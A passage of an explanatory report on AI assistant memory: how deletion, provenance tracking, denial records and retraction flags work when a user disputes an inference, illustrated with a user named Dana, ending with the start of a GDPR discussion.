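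Gemini lets users delete individual messages. The user said they lived in Paris, then asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. They deleted the four messages that contained or surrounded the mentions of Paris, but left replies about swimming in the Seine and visiting the Louvre. When the user then asked for a job application that named a preferred city, Gemini chose Paris. The conversation took place outside France, so Gemini is unlikely to have got the city from the user's location. Ohrimenko reported these results to the companies, which acknowledged the reports.

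These are single demonstrations, but an experiment in the same paper supports them. Two small OpenAI models were given facts about 100 invented people, and the user then asked them to forget one fact about each person. The facts stayed in the models' context, so the models could comply only by not using them. Afterwards gpt-4.1-nano still answered 96% of the questions about the facts it had been asked to forget, and gpt-5-nano answered 98.5%. On a second set of facts, about invented authors, gpt-5-nano's score rose from 89% to 95% after the requests. Ohrimenko suggests that this happened because each request repeated the fact, placing it closer to the question that followed. Asking a model to forget a fact is therefore not a substitute for deleting it.

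### Tracing what came from a message

To erase a message properly, the software has to know which later messages drew on it. Ohrimenko defines the dependence set of a message m, written Dep(m), as m itself, every reply the model wrote with m in its context, every reply it wrote with one of those replies in its context, and so on. As a formula,

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ whose context included m

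In the paper's example, message 1 is "I live in Paris". The user writes the odd-numbered messages and the model replies with the even-numbered ones. For each reply, the software records which messages were in the model's context.

| Reply | Messages in the model's context | Depends on message 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 1 and 7 | Yes |

Dep(1) is therefore messages 1, 2, 4 and 8. A search for "Paris" would find only messages 1 and 2, although a reader could work out the city from 4 and 8. Reply 8 would belong to the set even if the model's context had contained reply 4 but not message 1, because information can pass from one reply to the next after the original message has dropped out.

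Ohrimenko built a system, DeLLM, that records these links and deletes the whole set. In a test on 100 invented people, the models answered only 2.5% of questions about the forgotten facts after deletion, but still answered nearly all the questions about the other facts. Deleting by similarity of wording worked much worse. In a test on 20 of the people, a search loose enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate removed so many unrelated messages that accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 25.8%.

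The definition is strict because it includes replies that had the message in context but didn't use it. Ameur and colleagues also tried a looser rule that recorded only the three most similar items as the sources of each memory. Under this rule, the topics of 13 of the 71 secrets survived deletion with their largest model. None survived when they recorded everything the model had seen.

### Truth maintenance

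Programs kept records of this kind long before language models existed. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes programs that store a justification with each belief. If a program concludes C from A and B, it records that C depends on both. If it later retracts A, it uses that record to withdraw C as well, unless C has another justification. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) traces the idea of a separate module for this job to Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at MIT.

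Some recent memory systems for language models work in a similar way. *Stashbird* (2026) keeps a list of the conversations that support each stored relation. When a user deletes a conversation, the software takes it off the list and removes the relation only if the list is then empty. If three chats support "wants to leave her job" and Dana deletes the one about the resignation letter, the inference stays with two sources, even though the letter was by far the best evidence for it. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) still lists the reliability of such methods as an open question.

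Dana's case also differs from the simplest case of truth maintenance, in which someone withdraws a premise and the program has to find the conclusions that depend on it. Dana withdraws the conclusion but accepts the premises, since she did ask for all three things. Erasing Dep(m) for the stored inference would remove the later replies and summaries that used it, but not the three requests, because they came before the inference.

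Doyle's programs could trace a rejected conclusion back to the assumptions behind it and drop one of them. Here the faulty assumption is that Dana was asking on her own behalf. But a language model usually doesn't write such an assumption down, so there is nothing to retract. A designer could have the model record its assumptions whenever it stores an inference. Dana could then reject "the letter was for the user" and leave the rest alone.

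### What the remaining messages still support

DeLLM does not track links between a user's own messages, such as "I live in Paris" and "I usually run next to river Seine". Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, studied how much such messages reveal. They designed 456 secrets and placed them in 15 conversations of about 2,900 messages each. For every secret, at least one message states it outright, and about eight others support it without stating it. None of these supporting messages is enough to infer the secret alone, but an average of 16 different combinations of them are.

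In this benchmark, a deletion succeeds only if it removes every message that states the secret and at least one message from every combination that is sufficient to work it out. Dana's three requests show what this involves. Suppose that none of them would lead the assistant to conclude that she wants to leave, but any two would. There are then three sufficient pairs:

- the CV and the letter
- the CV and the salary comparison
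- the letter and the salary comparison

Any two of the three chats support the inference, so Dana has to delete two of them. Deleting only the letter would leave the CV and the salary comparison. If those two together suggested only that she wanted a pay rise, every sufficient pair would include the letter, and deleting it would be enough. Dana never stated the conclusion herself, so the statements to remove are the assistant's entry, its summary and any reply that repeats the conclusion.

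Zhang and colleagues measured success in two ways across five memory designs and four models. They first measured native recovery, which is whether the assistant still brings up the secret when asked about it in the normal way, with the model seeing only what the assistant's own search retrieves. They then measured residual recovery by giving the same model every surviving record connected with the secret, to see whether it could still be recovered from what remained in memory.

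In a store that retrieves single messages, the assistant could answer 91–95% of questions about the secret through its own search. Deleting the messages that stated the secret cut this to 57–60%. Across all five designs, however, the surviving records still supported answers to 85–99% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model choose ten of twenty messages found by a search and deleted those too, which lowered that share to 39–76%. In the single-message store, the assistant now answered only 8–11% of the questions through its own search, while the surviving records still supported answers to 41–46%. A user who checked the deletion by asking the assistant would usually have concluded that it had worked.

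The main problem was finding the right messages. In one case, the user asks the assistant to forget that a firm their company hired belongs to the wife of the chief financial officer. The secret follows from four facts: the company hired the firm, the wife owns it, she is married to a particular man, and he is the chief financial officer. Two messages support each fact, and deleting both messages for any one fact is enough to prevent the inference. But one of the messages about the marriage, which mentions a table for the couple's wedding anniversary, shares almost no words with the request, so it ranked 45th in the search. When the model was given twenty candidates, it deleted one message for each of two facts, so all four facts still had support. When it was given fifty, it deleted both messages about the marriage, and nobody could work out the secret any longer.

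Widening the search helped more than increasing the number of deletions. On 144 of the secrets, considering sixty candidates instead of twenty, with ten deletions in both cases, lowered residual recovery by 12.5–23.9 points. Deleting all twenty of the original candidates lowered it by at most 6.5 points. In the three designs that also write summaries or other derived memories, roughly two thirds of the extra messages the model deleted were unrelated to the secret.

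These percentages don't predict how often a real assistant would reveal something, because the researchers wrote each trail to support its secret and their test offered the right answer as one of four options. A real user's chats may contain much weaker evidence for a deleted fact. But an inference usually has supporting evidence, because the system drew the conclusion from it.

### Comparing the result with a memory that never held the exchange

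A designer can check a deletion by comparing the resulting memory with one that never contained the deleted material, as Saleh and colleagues did with their second set of users. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, applied this test to the internal memory that a model computes while reading a conversation. Ramesh modified Gemma 3, an open model from Google, so that software could find and exclude the parts of that memory that came from a particular exchange. Ramesh then compared the result with a rerun in which the model reread the conversation with that exchange left out.

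In one conversation, a user mentions a mortgage pre-approval of $350,000 and later updates it to $400,000. The test deletes the update. When Ramesh only told the model to forget the update, it still gave $400,000. After the edit, it gave $350,000, as it had in the rerun, and could still find an unrelated video it had recommended earlier.

Across 96 conversations, the model revealed the deleted answer in 54 when told to forget it, in 15 after the edit and in 13 in the rerun, where it never saw the exchange. Zero is therefore the wrong target for an edit, since the model can still guess the answer or find it in other messages. The 96 conversations are variants of only 32 cases, too few to establish that editing works as well as rerunning.

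Finer tests did find differences. For each of 16 records, a statistical attack did better than chance at telling an edited memory from one that had never held the record. In a smaller pilot, the edit made the deleted answers less likely than the rerun did, and an unusually low probability can itself be a sign that something is missing. The edit also saved no time. In a separate timing test, it took about as long as rerunning the modified model and about 36 times as long as rerunning the original one. For memory stored as text, a designer may do better to rebuild the summary from the remaining chats than to edit it.

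Rerunning can fail too, because it uses the remaining messages unchanged. If a later reply repeats the deleted fact, the rerun restores it.

The test has a more basic limit in Dana's case, because there is no exchange to leave out. If the designer removes the stored inference, keeps her chats and reruns the memory system, the system may conclude again that she wants to leave. The edited memory would then pass the test by matching a rerun that is just as wrong about her. For a disputed inference, it is more useful to run the memory writer several times on the chats Dana wants to keep and count how often the conclusion comes back.

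### How the conclusion returns

Re-derivation occurs when a system draws an erased inference again from evidence that is still stored. The studies of deletion mostly concern facts that a user disclosed, such as a door code or a city. Nobody can reconstruct a random door code from a conversation about furniture once every copy of the code is gone, but an erased inference can return because a model has already worked it out at least once from the messages that remain.

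The usual repair after a deletion makes this more likely. Ameur and colleagues show that if a user deletes a random share p of all messages, a memory that drew on f of them survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f, so a memory with many sources is easily lost. If the user deletes 1% of messages, a memory with 4 sources has a 96% chance of surviving, but one with 100 sources has a 37% chance. In their main test, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of the memories when the model wrote them from whole sessions and earlier summaries, and 3.8% when it wrote them from four messages at a time.

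The paper's remedy is to write the lost memories again from the surviving messages. For the whole-session memories, this raised the question-answering score from 13.8 to 27.9, close to the 27.8 it had been before the deletion. This is ideal for Alice's door code, because the new memories can't contain the code. But in Dana's case, the same step could restore the inference "wants to leave her job".

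Even a small chance of making the same inference again adds up if the assistant updates its memory often. Suppose it rewrites Dana's summary daily, with a 5% chance each time of concluding that she wants to leave. If the rewrites were independent, the probability that the inference returns within 30 days would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model that reads the same chats tends to reach the same result each time. But Dana will also have new chats, and she may ask about notice periods for her brother again next month.

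The same problem arises in databases. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that deletes an employee's salary band but keeps the employee's team, job title and level. Colleagues with the same three values are all in band B4, so anyone can infer the deleted band. New records can also strengthen a pattern that was too weak to reveal anything at the time of the deletion. The paper therefore treats erasure as something a system has to keep maintaining.

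### Deleting or hiding the evidence

The most direct way to stop the software from drawing the inference again is to delete enough of Dana's chats that the rest no longer support it. The software can use provenance to find where to start, and it could show her the smallest set of chats that would need to go. But she would also lose accurate records that she may need, such as the current version of her CV.

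The software could instead leave the chats in her history but stop the assistant from reading them. Ohrimenko accepts this as deletion because the aim is to keep the messages out of the model's context. Dana could still open her CV, but to get help with it she would have to paste it into a new chat, which would be new evidence for the inference. If the software hides the chats only from the process that writes her summary, the assistant can still find them in a search and draw the conclusion while answering her.

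Chakraborty and colleagues point out that when a system deletes extra data to protect a value, the choice of what to delete may itself reveal that value. On a work account, an administrator who noticed that Dana had removed a CV, a letter and a salary comparison could guess why.

### Blocking the conclusion

If Dana wants the system to keep using her chats, it can block the inference. This requires a denial record, a stored note that the user rejected an inference, which the software checks before it saves or uses anything similar. OpenAI does something like this for age, since it has to remember that an adult has verified their age to stop predicting it.

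Blocking only exact copies of a deleted inference misses too much. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that stores a keyed hash of the deleted text, a scrambled code from which nobody can read the original. The filter scrambles each new entry in the same way before the system saves it, and rejects exact matches. This reliably stopped the model from saving the secret again, but it did not affect copies already in memory, and by design it does not catch paraphrases. A filter for "wants to leave her job" would let "preparing for a career change" through. To catch both, the software has to compare meanings, which requires a readable description of what Dana rejected.

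*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for coding assistants that records a deletion without keeping the deleted value. The system files each fact under a heading, such as the database that a payments service uses. When a user deletes a fact, the system leaves a marker, called a tombstone, under that heading. It also blocks the deleted messages from being processed again and never accepts the assistant's own messages as a source, which would stop the assistant's old advice about resigning from becoming evidence. The user can still state the fact again later. In tests on invented coding conversations, no deleted value reached the model after a user had described what to forget.

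This protection depends partly on removing the source messages, which Dana wants to keep. A tombstone under "job plans" would help only if the software also blocked new guesses from her old chats under that heading. It could then store "I'm leaving in June" if Dana said so herself, but not another conclusion drawn from her CV.

### Not making inferences about the subject

The system could also stop drawing conclusions about Dana's work and store only what she says about it. *LEDGER* has a similar check, which keeps a value only if its words appear in the message it came from. "Asked for help with a resignation letter" could pass in some form, but "wants to leave her job" would fail, because Dana never wrote it.

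A rule against storing inferences would make the assistant lose good ones along with bad ones. Unless the rule applied only to certain subjects, the assistant could not record, after three corrections, that a user prefers dates with the day before the month. The rule also wouldn't stop the model from making the same guess while it writes an answer.

Unlike a personal block, a restriction of this kind doesn't require the system to record that Dana objected if it applies to everyone, as Claude's default limits on sensitive topics do. If she switches it on herself, the setting does reveal something about her, but "no inferences about work" reveals far less than "denies wanting to leave her job".

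### Why full erasure and lasting prevention conflict

A system that has erased every trace of an inference cannot recognise it if it returns. *MMLA* (2026), a proposed design for AI memory, gives a formal version of this limit. Under the paper's assumptions, an old value can't return without authorisation while its tombstone (the marker that it was deleted) remains, but the guarantee ends when the system removes the tombstone. The record of Dana's denial is also a trace of the inference, and deleting it removes the protection against the inference returning.

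A designer can make the record less revealing, but then it usually works less well. A hash hides the text but catches only exact matches. A bare heading such as "job plans" covers every wording, but it also blocks harmless conclusions about her career. A full sentence is the most precise, but anyone who reads it learns what the assistant once inferred. It also carries the risk suggested by Ohrimenko's experiment, because a model that reads the words "does not want to leave her job" may bring the subject up again.

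Which of these matters more depends on why Dana objected. If the letter was for her brother, a note saying so does her little harm and saves her from correcting the same mistake every month. If she is about to resign and uses a work account, the note could harm her as much as the inference. She would then do better to delete the chats as well, leave no note, and accept that the assistant may infer her plans again if she keeps using it to prepare to leave.

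The assistant can describe the choice without asking the user for her reason: "I can keep a short note so that I don't assume this again, or I can remove everything, but then I might draw the same conclusion from your other chats." If she chooses to remove everything, the software should also list the chats that led to the conclusion, so that she can decide which to delete.

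## Keeping a disputed inference on record without acting on it

A designer who flags the inference "wants to leave her job" as disputed has to record the disagreement and keep the inference out of the assistant's answers. Tutoring programs in the 1990s could already store a disagreement with a user. In a chat assistant, however, a language model may read the record and act on the disputed claim anyway.

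### Storing both sides of a disagreement

Mr Collins, a 1995 program for learners of Portuguese, kept two assessments of how well a learner knew each grammar rule, the program's and the learner's own, each with a level of confidence. Learners could read the program's assessment and argue against it, and the program could defend it. In a preliminary evaluation, students were willing to inspect the program's assessments and challenged those they disagreed with. In this format, Dana's entry would read "Wants to leave her job. Assistant: almost sure. Dana: very sure this is wrong."

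The later CALMsystem added a chatbot through which primary-school children could discuss differences between their own assessment of their knowledge and the system's. Children became better at judging what they knew, and those who could argue through the chatbot improved more than those who could only read the system's assessment. The gap between the two assessments also narrowed.

A tutoring program can settle a dispute by setting another exercise, and arguing with the program helps learners think about what they know. An assistant can't set an exercise to establish whether Dana wants to leave, and if it argued with her, it would be pressing her to explain herself. The assistant's designer should therefore copy only the way the program stores a disputed inference alongside the person's objection, much as a medical or credit file can include a person's statement of disagreement.

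Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, developed a method called accretion, in which the system stores evidence with its source and leaves the conclusion until a program needs one. Dana's entry would then be a list:

- 3 March, observed: asked for edits to a CV
- 11 March, observed: asked for help with a resignation letter
- 24 March, observed: asked for a salary comparison
- 2 April, stated by Dana: "wants to leave her job" is wrong

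A rule called a resolver turns the list into a value, and different programs can use different resolvers. One for career advice could rank Dana's statements above anything the system observed. One for recipes could leave out nuts at any hint of an allergy. That flexibility suits an assistant, but Kay's resolvers were fixed rules. A language model given the list instead may interpret it differently each time, and its input will include three requests and only one denial.

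### Records with a status

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, describe a modern relative of these systems. One language model, the writer, reads a user's history and current request, then writes short records for a second model, the agent, which answers. Each record has a claim, the evidence for it, a scope (the situations in which it applies) and a status of active, superseded or retracted. Dana's would look like this:

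"Wants to leave her job | evidence: 3, 11 and 24 March | scope: career questions | status: retracted"

A status can express differences that a probability cannot. Lu and colleagues point out that a correction changes what the assistant believes happened, while a new preference changes what the user wants now. A request to stop using information restricts its use without making it false. "Retracted" therefore fits Dana if she is leaving and wants privacy. It fits less well if she has only said "that's wrong", because it isn't yet clear which of these she means. A designer could add a fourth status, "disputed", so that the record doesn't contain a guess about her motive.

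Lu and colleagues also argue for keeping the text of a withdrawn claim. In their example, an assistant says "Since you love modernist architecture" to a user, who asks it to forget that they prefer modernist to colonial styles. The user later asks for striking contemporary buildings to study before a renovation, and a benchmark offers four possible replies. Three cite the withdrawn preference in different words. The fourth recommends work by Frank Lloyd Wright and Antoni Gaudí without mentioning the preference.

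The agent had two retracted records, one that mentioned only the topic of architecture and one that stated the preference. It compared each reply with the more specific record and correctly chose the fourth. Lu and colleagues conclude that the agent could not have identified the paraphrases without the preference in its memory, and that a record of the preference with no status might have supported the wrong replies.

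This supports giving the original claim to the software that checks new entries more than giving it to the assistant that writes the text. The checking software has to recognise rewordings of what Dana rejected. The benchmark supplied the paraphrases, but an assistant that knew nothing of the preference would have little reason to write "given your preference for modernist architecture".

Recording a retraction does not ensure that the agent follows it. Lu and colleagues wrote short histories on ten topics and varied whether a preference was active, superseded or retracted, while keeping the multiple-choice question the same. The memory writer recorded the retraction in all ten memories, but an agent running Qwen3.5-397B answered one of the ten questions correctly, and one running DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered two. When the memory writer used plain text without the extra fields, it marked none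 of the retractions, and the Qwen agent got all ten questions wrong.

Both agents did much better when a new preference had replaced the old one, answering nine of ten questions correctly. A replacement may be easier to follow than a retraction because it gives the agent something to use, not just something to avoid. Ten questions are too few to measure either rate precisely, but the gap is large. If Dana explains that the letter was for her brother, the assistant should store that as a fact, because the instruction "do not assume that she is leaving" may protect her much less.

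### Requests to forget in PersonaMem-v2

The architecture question comes from *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that simulates 1,000 users who mostly reveal their preferences indirectly, for example while asking for help with an email. Some later ask the chatbot not to remember something. The benchmark includes 5,000 test questions, each with four plausible replies. After a request to forget, the right reply is a generic one that doesn't use the withdrawn information.

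In *Reglos*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared their memory system, also called Reglos, with three others, using the same model to answer questions with each. On questions that followed a request to forget, Reglos scored 78.1%, MemOS 61.3%, EverOS 42.8% and Mem0 11.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so Mem0 seems to have steered the model towards the information the user had withdrawn.

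An early version of Reglos made a similar mistake. It treated "please forget that I take sertraline", an antidepressant, as a request to remember, and stored the fact with extra emphasis. It answered none of nine development questions on forgetting correctly. Yang and colleagues changed the system to expire the matching facts and keep a record of the request. They also instructed the answering model to prefer a reply that didn't rely on anything forgotten, even if it was more generic. The system then answered eight of the nine questions correctly, and twelve of fourteen in a separate set.

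A flag that the model reads can therefore work better than the HabitusMem probes suggest, perhaps because the instruction described an acceptable reply as well as a forbidden one. But Yang and colleagues developed Reglos on the same kind of questions as those in the test, though about different users, so it may score lower on other kinds of requests.

The mistake about Dana's brother could be harder to prevent. Reglos answered only 35.4% of questions about another person's preferences correctly, and the other memory systems no more than 20.5%. Yang and colleagues explain that the software often stores a sister's or colleague's preference as the user's own, and every later step then relies on that error. A correction about the letter should therefore name its owner, because a later process could misread "the letter was not hers" on its own.

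### Why "do not mention this" can fail

If the answering model reads a flagged claim, it has to process the claim to avoid using it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied this problem by giving Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 2,500 prompts, each with an obvious one-word answer, and telling it not to use that word. For example, it had to answer a question about the capital of France without using "Paris".

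Let P₀ be the probability that the model gives the forbidden word when nobody has forbidden it. Rana found that the probability of breaking the rule was roughly

P(violation) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when P₀ was below 0.2, but in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. In most failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability, but not enough. It made the word more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

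By this formula, a word with a P₀ of 0.9 would still appear in about 39% of answers after the prohibition. If the designer could remove enough context to reduce P₀ to 0.2, the word would appear in 20% of answers without the prohibition and about 8% with it. These exact figures won't carry over to Dana's assistant, which writes long answers with a newer model. But they are a reason to remove the entry and the chats behind it from the prompt before relying on an instruction to ignore them.

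Text between an instruction and the answer can weaken the instruction. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models the instruction "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word became more likely, and this rebound was stronger when the intervening text was longer or related to the topic. Repeating the surrounding material helped the models suppress the word, and the rebound was minimal or absent in one of the largest models, GPT-OSS-20B.

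Dana's flag might therefore be least reliable in a long conversation about her work, where she needs it most. However, Mann and colleagues measured the probability of a word and did not test full answers, and several of their models were very small.

An assistant can also avoid the forbidden words but still write about the idea. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for descriptions that left out a concept, such as an Arctic scene without a white bear. The forbidden words disappeared, but the text was still slightly closer in meaning to the concept than text from prompts that didn't mention it. The difference was 0.012 on their similarity measure, or 0.23 standard deviations.

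When told not to mention self-harm, for example, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. Similarly, Dana's assistant might never mention her leaving but repeatedly bring up repayment clauses and the importance of keeping her options open. Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that named the concept from their analysis of suppression, so the absence of forbidden words is weaker evidence than it seems. The shift in meaning is also small, and the experiments covered only three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

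The agents that ignored most of the retractions in the HabitusMem probes ran on recent models, one of them with 397 billion parameters. Newer and larger models generally follow instructions better, but a designer cannot assume that size alone will make an agent heed retractions.

### Showing the flag or withholding the claim

A designer can show the flagged claim to the answering model with an instruction not to use it. Alternatively, the software can withhold the claim from that model and give the record of the user's denial only to the memory writer, the process that turns chats into stored entries, so that it doesn't save the inference again.

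Reglos provides some evidence for combining these approaches. A version that showed the answering model a list of facts the user wanted forgotten scored 64.4% on the test questions about forgetting. Yang and colleagues then trained a search component to find the past exchange most relevant to each request. If that exchange concerned one of those facts, the software withheld the whole memory. A separate check compared the candidate replies with the list and marked any that relied on a listed fact. The score rose to 78.1%.

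Both protections seem to have helped. On a separate set covering all question types, the full system scored 69.6%, compared with 63.4% without the reply check and 65.9% without the rule for withholding memory. But the new version needed 4.5 more model calls per question, and withholding the whole memory also hides facts the user wants the assistant to use. For Dana, the software should withhold only the disputed entry and anything that repeats it.

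The answering model cannot leak or misapply an inference that is withheld from it. But the assistant might still reach the same conclusion by searching Dana's old chats, without any warning that she rejected it. The software can use provenance to prevent this, leaving out any of the three messages listed in the denial record when a search for career advice returns them. It can still supply Dana's CV if she asks for it.

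The memory writer can also make mistakes, since it is usually a language model too. After reading Dana's denial, it might write "happy in her job", which she never said, or "has discussed leaving her job", which restores most of the inference. In *KEEPER*'s household simulation, where a corrected location later became wrong again, each new memory was a rewrite of the previous one. The false claim about the pot became vague and then disappeared, although no update explicitly corrected it.

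A denial kept only in a memory summary could fade in the same way. The designer should store it separately, where the writer can read it but not change it, and have the software check every new entry against it before saving. HabitusMem has a related weakness, because its writer reads only the part of the chat history that fits its input limit. For PersonaMem-v2, that part is the beginning of each history, so the writer might never see a denial near the end. The software should therefore always give the writer the denial record along with the chats.

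Some users may like having this control when the assistant saves a memory. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 cases in which people wanted an assistant to forget something they had told it, and sorted them into 15 categories. They then built FENCE, a tool that keeps conversations in the user's chosen categories out of memory but lets the assistant use the information in the current chat. Users can also make exceptions.

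Fifteen people who tried FENCE said it was more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards, and they had a clearer idea of what the assistant would remember. All of them had previously wanted an assistant not to remember something, so they may have been unusually receptive. FENCE also covers whole subjects that a user discloses, while a denial record blocks one conclusion and lets the assistant remember the rest of the conversation.

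The answering model should receive a flagged claim when the designer has approved a use that depends on it. For instance, an inference restricted to safety uses has to reach the model when a relevant danger comes up. The model should also receive any replacement fact, such as whose letter it was, so that it has accurate information to use. When a user denies a claim without explaining why, as Dana did, withholding the claim from the model is the better default.

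### A denial record for Dana

Suppose Dana objects on 2 April without giving a reason and agrees to let the assistant keep a note. The software could store the following record.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Rejected claim | Wants to leave her current job |
| Origin | Inferred by the assistant; Dana did not say it |
| Evidence | CV edits, 3 March; resignation letter, 11 March; salary comparison, 24 March |
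| Dana's words | "That's wrong" |
| Status | Disputed since 2 April; no reason given |
| Replacement fact | None |
| Scope of the block | Any wording that implies she plans or hopes to leave this job |
| Who can read it | Dana, the memory writer and the software that checks new entries |
| Use in answers | None |
| Reopen | Only after a new statement from Dana |
| Next review | 2 October, or when Dana deletes the source chats |

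The record quotes Dana because a paraphrase can change what she said. "Denies wanting to leave" sounds like an answer to an accusation, and "wants to stay" goes further than she did. The record also omits the assistant's estimate that the inference is still 56% likely to be true. The block applies whatever the estimate is, and anyone who later read that number might take it as a reason to doubt her.

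The scope has to be wide enough to catch "preparing for a career change" but narrow enough to allow "is applying for a promotion at her current company". The software can test this by giving the checker a few examples of each kind before relying on the record.

If Dana later explains that the resignation letter was her brother's, the status becomes "corrected" and the replacement fact, which the answering model can see, becomes "Asked on 11 March for help with her brother's resignation letter". If she instead says she has changed her mind, the status becomes "past", with a date.

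### What Dana sees in her profile

Dana's profile should tell her that the record exists without displaying the claim to anyone who happens to be looking at her screen. The collapsed line could read:

"Work: you marked one item as wrong. The assistant doesn't use it in answers."

If she opens it, she could see:

"The assistant guessed from three chats in March that you wanted to leave your job. You said on 2 April that this was wrong. We keep this note so that the assistant doesn't make the same guess again."

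Below that, she could see the chats, correct the item, or delete the note. Before she deletes it, the software should warn her that the assistant might make the guess again. The word "guessed" makes clear that she never said it. The wording also doesn't require her to prove anything, unlike the side-by-side confidence levels in Mr Collins.

If the answering model still receives the claim with an instruction to ignore it, the profile should instead read "We've told the assistant not to use this, but it may still affect some answers." A designer who doesn't want to show users that sentence has a good reason to withhold the claim from the model.

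In Reglos, users can inspect, correct and delete their memories, and undo changes to them. An undo option for Dana's flag would help if she pressed the wrong button or someone else used her account. The software should ask her to confirm before it starts using the inference again, since that undoes her objection.

### Testing with paraphrased and indirect questions

To test whether the assistant still acts on the flagged inference, a tester can ask it the same questions in new conversations, using three versions of Dana's memory. The first contains the inference in active use, the second contains the flagged inference and the denial record, and the third has never contained the inference or the chats behind it. Asking the assistant "Do I want to leave my job?" tests much less, because it could answer "I don't know" and still base career advice on the inference.

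| Type of question | Example | What the tester looks for in the flagged version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "What do you think my job plans are?" | It doesn't state or hint at the rejected claim |
| Paraphrased | "Am I looking for a fresh start somewhere else?" | It doesn't agree because of the old chats |
| Indirect | "Should I join the two-year training scheme?" | It doesn't assume that she will leave early |
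| Indirect, later in a chat | The same question after a long discussion of her work | The flag still holds |
| Opposite error | "Is it worth asking about flexible hours?" | It doesn't assume that she has promised to stay |
| Unrelated memory | "Can you find my latest CV?" | It can still help |
| New statement | "I've decided to leave in June. What should I do first?" | It accepts what she has just said |

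The tester should compare the flagged version with the version that never held the inference, which may also warn Dana that employers sometimes reclaim training fees. The flag has failed if the flagged version gives such warnings more often or makes them sound more personal. The tester should also put each question to the version that actively uses the inference, to check that the question can reveal the problem. If that version answers no differently from the one that never held the inference, the tester needs a better question.

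Dana's questions should be open-ended because multiple-choice tests can give a misleading picture. When Lu and colleagues gave the Qwen agent a user's full history, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 44.6% to 56.9%, but its score for open-ended answers fell slightly, from 0.256 to 0.227. Lu and colleagues suggest that the options helped the agent recognise the relevant preference. Whoever grades Dana's answers should not know which version of the memory produced them, and should judge the advice as well as the wording.

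The questions about the CV and the June departure prevent a system from passing by forgetting too much. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests whether systems forget what a user specifies, preserve other information and learn new facts afterwards. No system fully satisfied more than 1.5% of the requests, and most satisfied none. With one model, LangMem had the highest forgetting score of the memory systems, 37.9%, but its score for preserving other information fell to 20.0%. Learning new facts was easier, with accuracy of at least 71.1%.

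A few successful answers are not enough to show that the flagged version is reliable. If it makes no mistakes in 10 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. With no mistakes in 300 runs, the limit falls to about 1%. The tester should spread the runs over many wordings, because repeating one question mostly measures how the assistant handles that question. The tester should also repeat the tests after the memory writer has updated the profile several times, and whenever the company changes the model.

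### When to reopen or remove a flag

Dana can reopen the subject by saying something new about it. If she writes "I've handed in my notice", the assistant should store that as a new entry with its own date and source, and mark the dispute as closed. It should not reactivate the March inference, because her statement in June doesn't show that she wanted to leave in March.

The assistant should not reopen the disputed inference because of more evidence of the same kind, such as another CV edit in May, or because of anything she says in reply to its own hints about leaving.

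Sometimes new evidence matters to a question Dana is asking. Suppose she asks about the training scheme after several chats about interviews at other companies. The assistant can ask, "Do you expect to stay for the full two years?" Anyone advising her on the scheme might ask that, and she can answer without discussing the old inference. The assistant shouldn't ask just to update its records.

The claim and the block against it don't need to be kept for the same length of time. Whether Dana wanted to leave in March will matter little a year later, so the software can delete the evidence list and the details of the dispute once they are no longer likely to help her. But the assistant could draw the same conclusion again for as long as the source chats remain available, so the block should last until she deletes those chats or asks the company to remove the block.

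If Dana changes employer, the old record should not apply to her new job, because her denial was about the previous one. Blocking the assistant from drawing conclusions from the March chats may still be useful, since it could otherwise mistake the old resignation letter for a new one.

On a record's review date, the company should consider removing it, and the inference should never become active again by default. If nobody reviews Dana's record by 2 October, the software can delete the stored evidence and keep only the block. Safety flags need a firmer limit, because the company may be keeping them against the user's wishes. The software should erase each flag on its expiry date unless a reviewer finds a current reason to renew it and tells the user how to appeal.

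## What data protection law requires when a person disputes an inference

Dana's legal rights over the inference "wants to leave her job" depend on where she lives. In the EU she could rely on the GDPR. In Leeds her rights would be much the same, because the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, with the same article numbers, after leaving the EU. The United States has no general equivalent, but California's privacy law covers inferences, and federal rules on medical and credit records offer two models for handling a dispute.

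Much of the European case law comes from disputes about exams, immigration files and public registers, so applying it to an assistant's memory often means arguing by analogy.

### When an inference is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal notes behind the decisions in their cases. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the facts about an applicant in such a note were personal data but the official's legal analysis was not. An applicant therefore could not use data protection law to have the analysis rewritten.

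The Court took a broader view in *Nowak* (2017), in which a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked for his marked script. It ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, if they relate to the person.

"Wants to leave her job" is closer to an examiner's comment than to a legal analysis, because it describes Dana and affects the answers she gets. Häuselmann and Custers argue in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (2024) that inferences generated by AI are personal data too. This is close to settled for an entry stored under a user's account. It is less clear what Dana could correct if the assistant stores no entry and draws the conclusion from old chats each time it answers.

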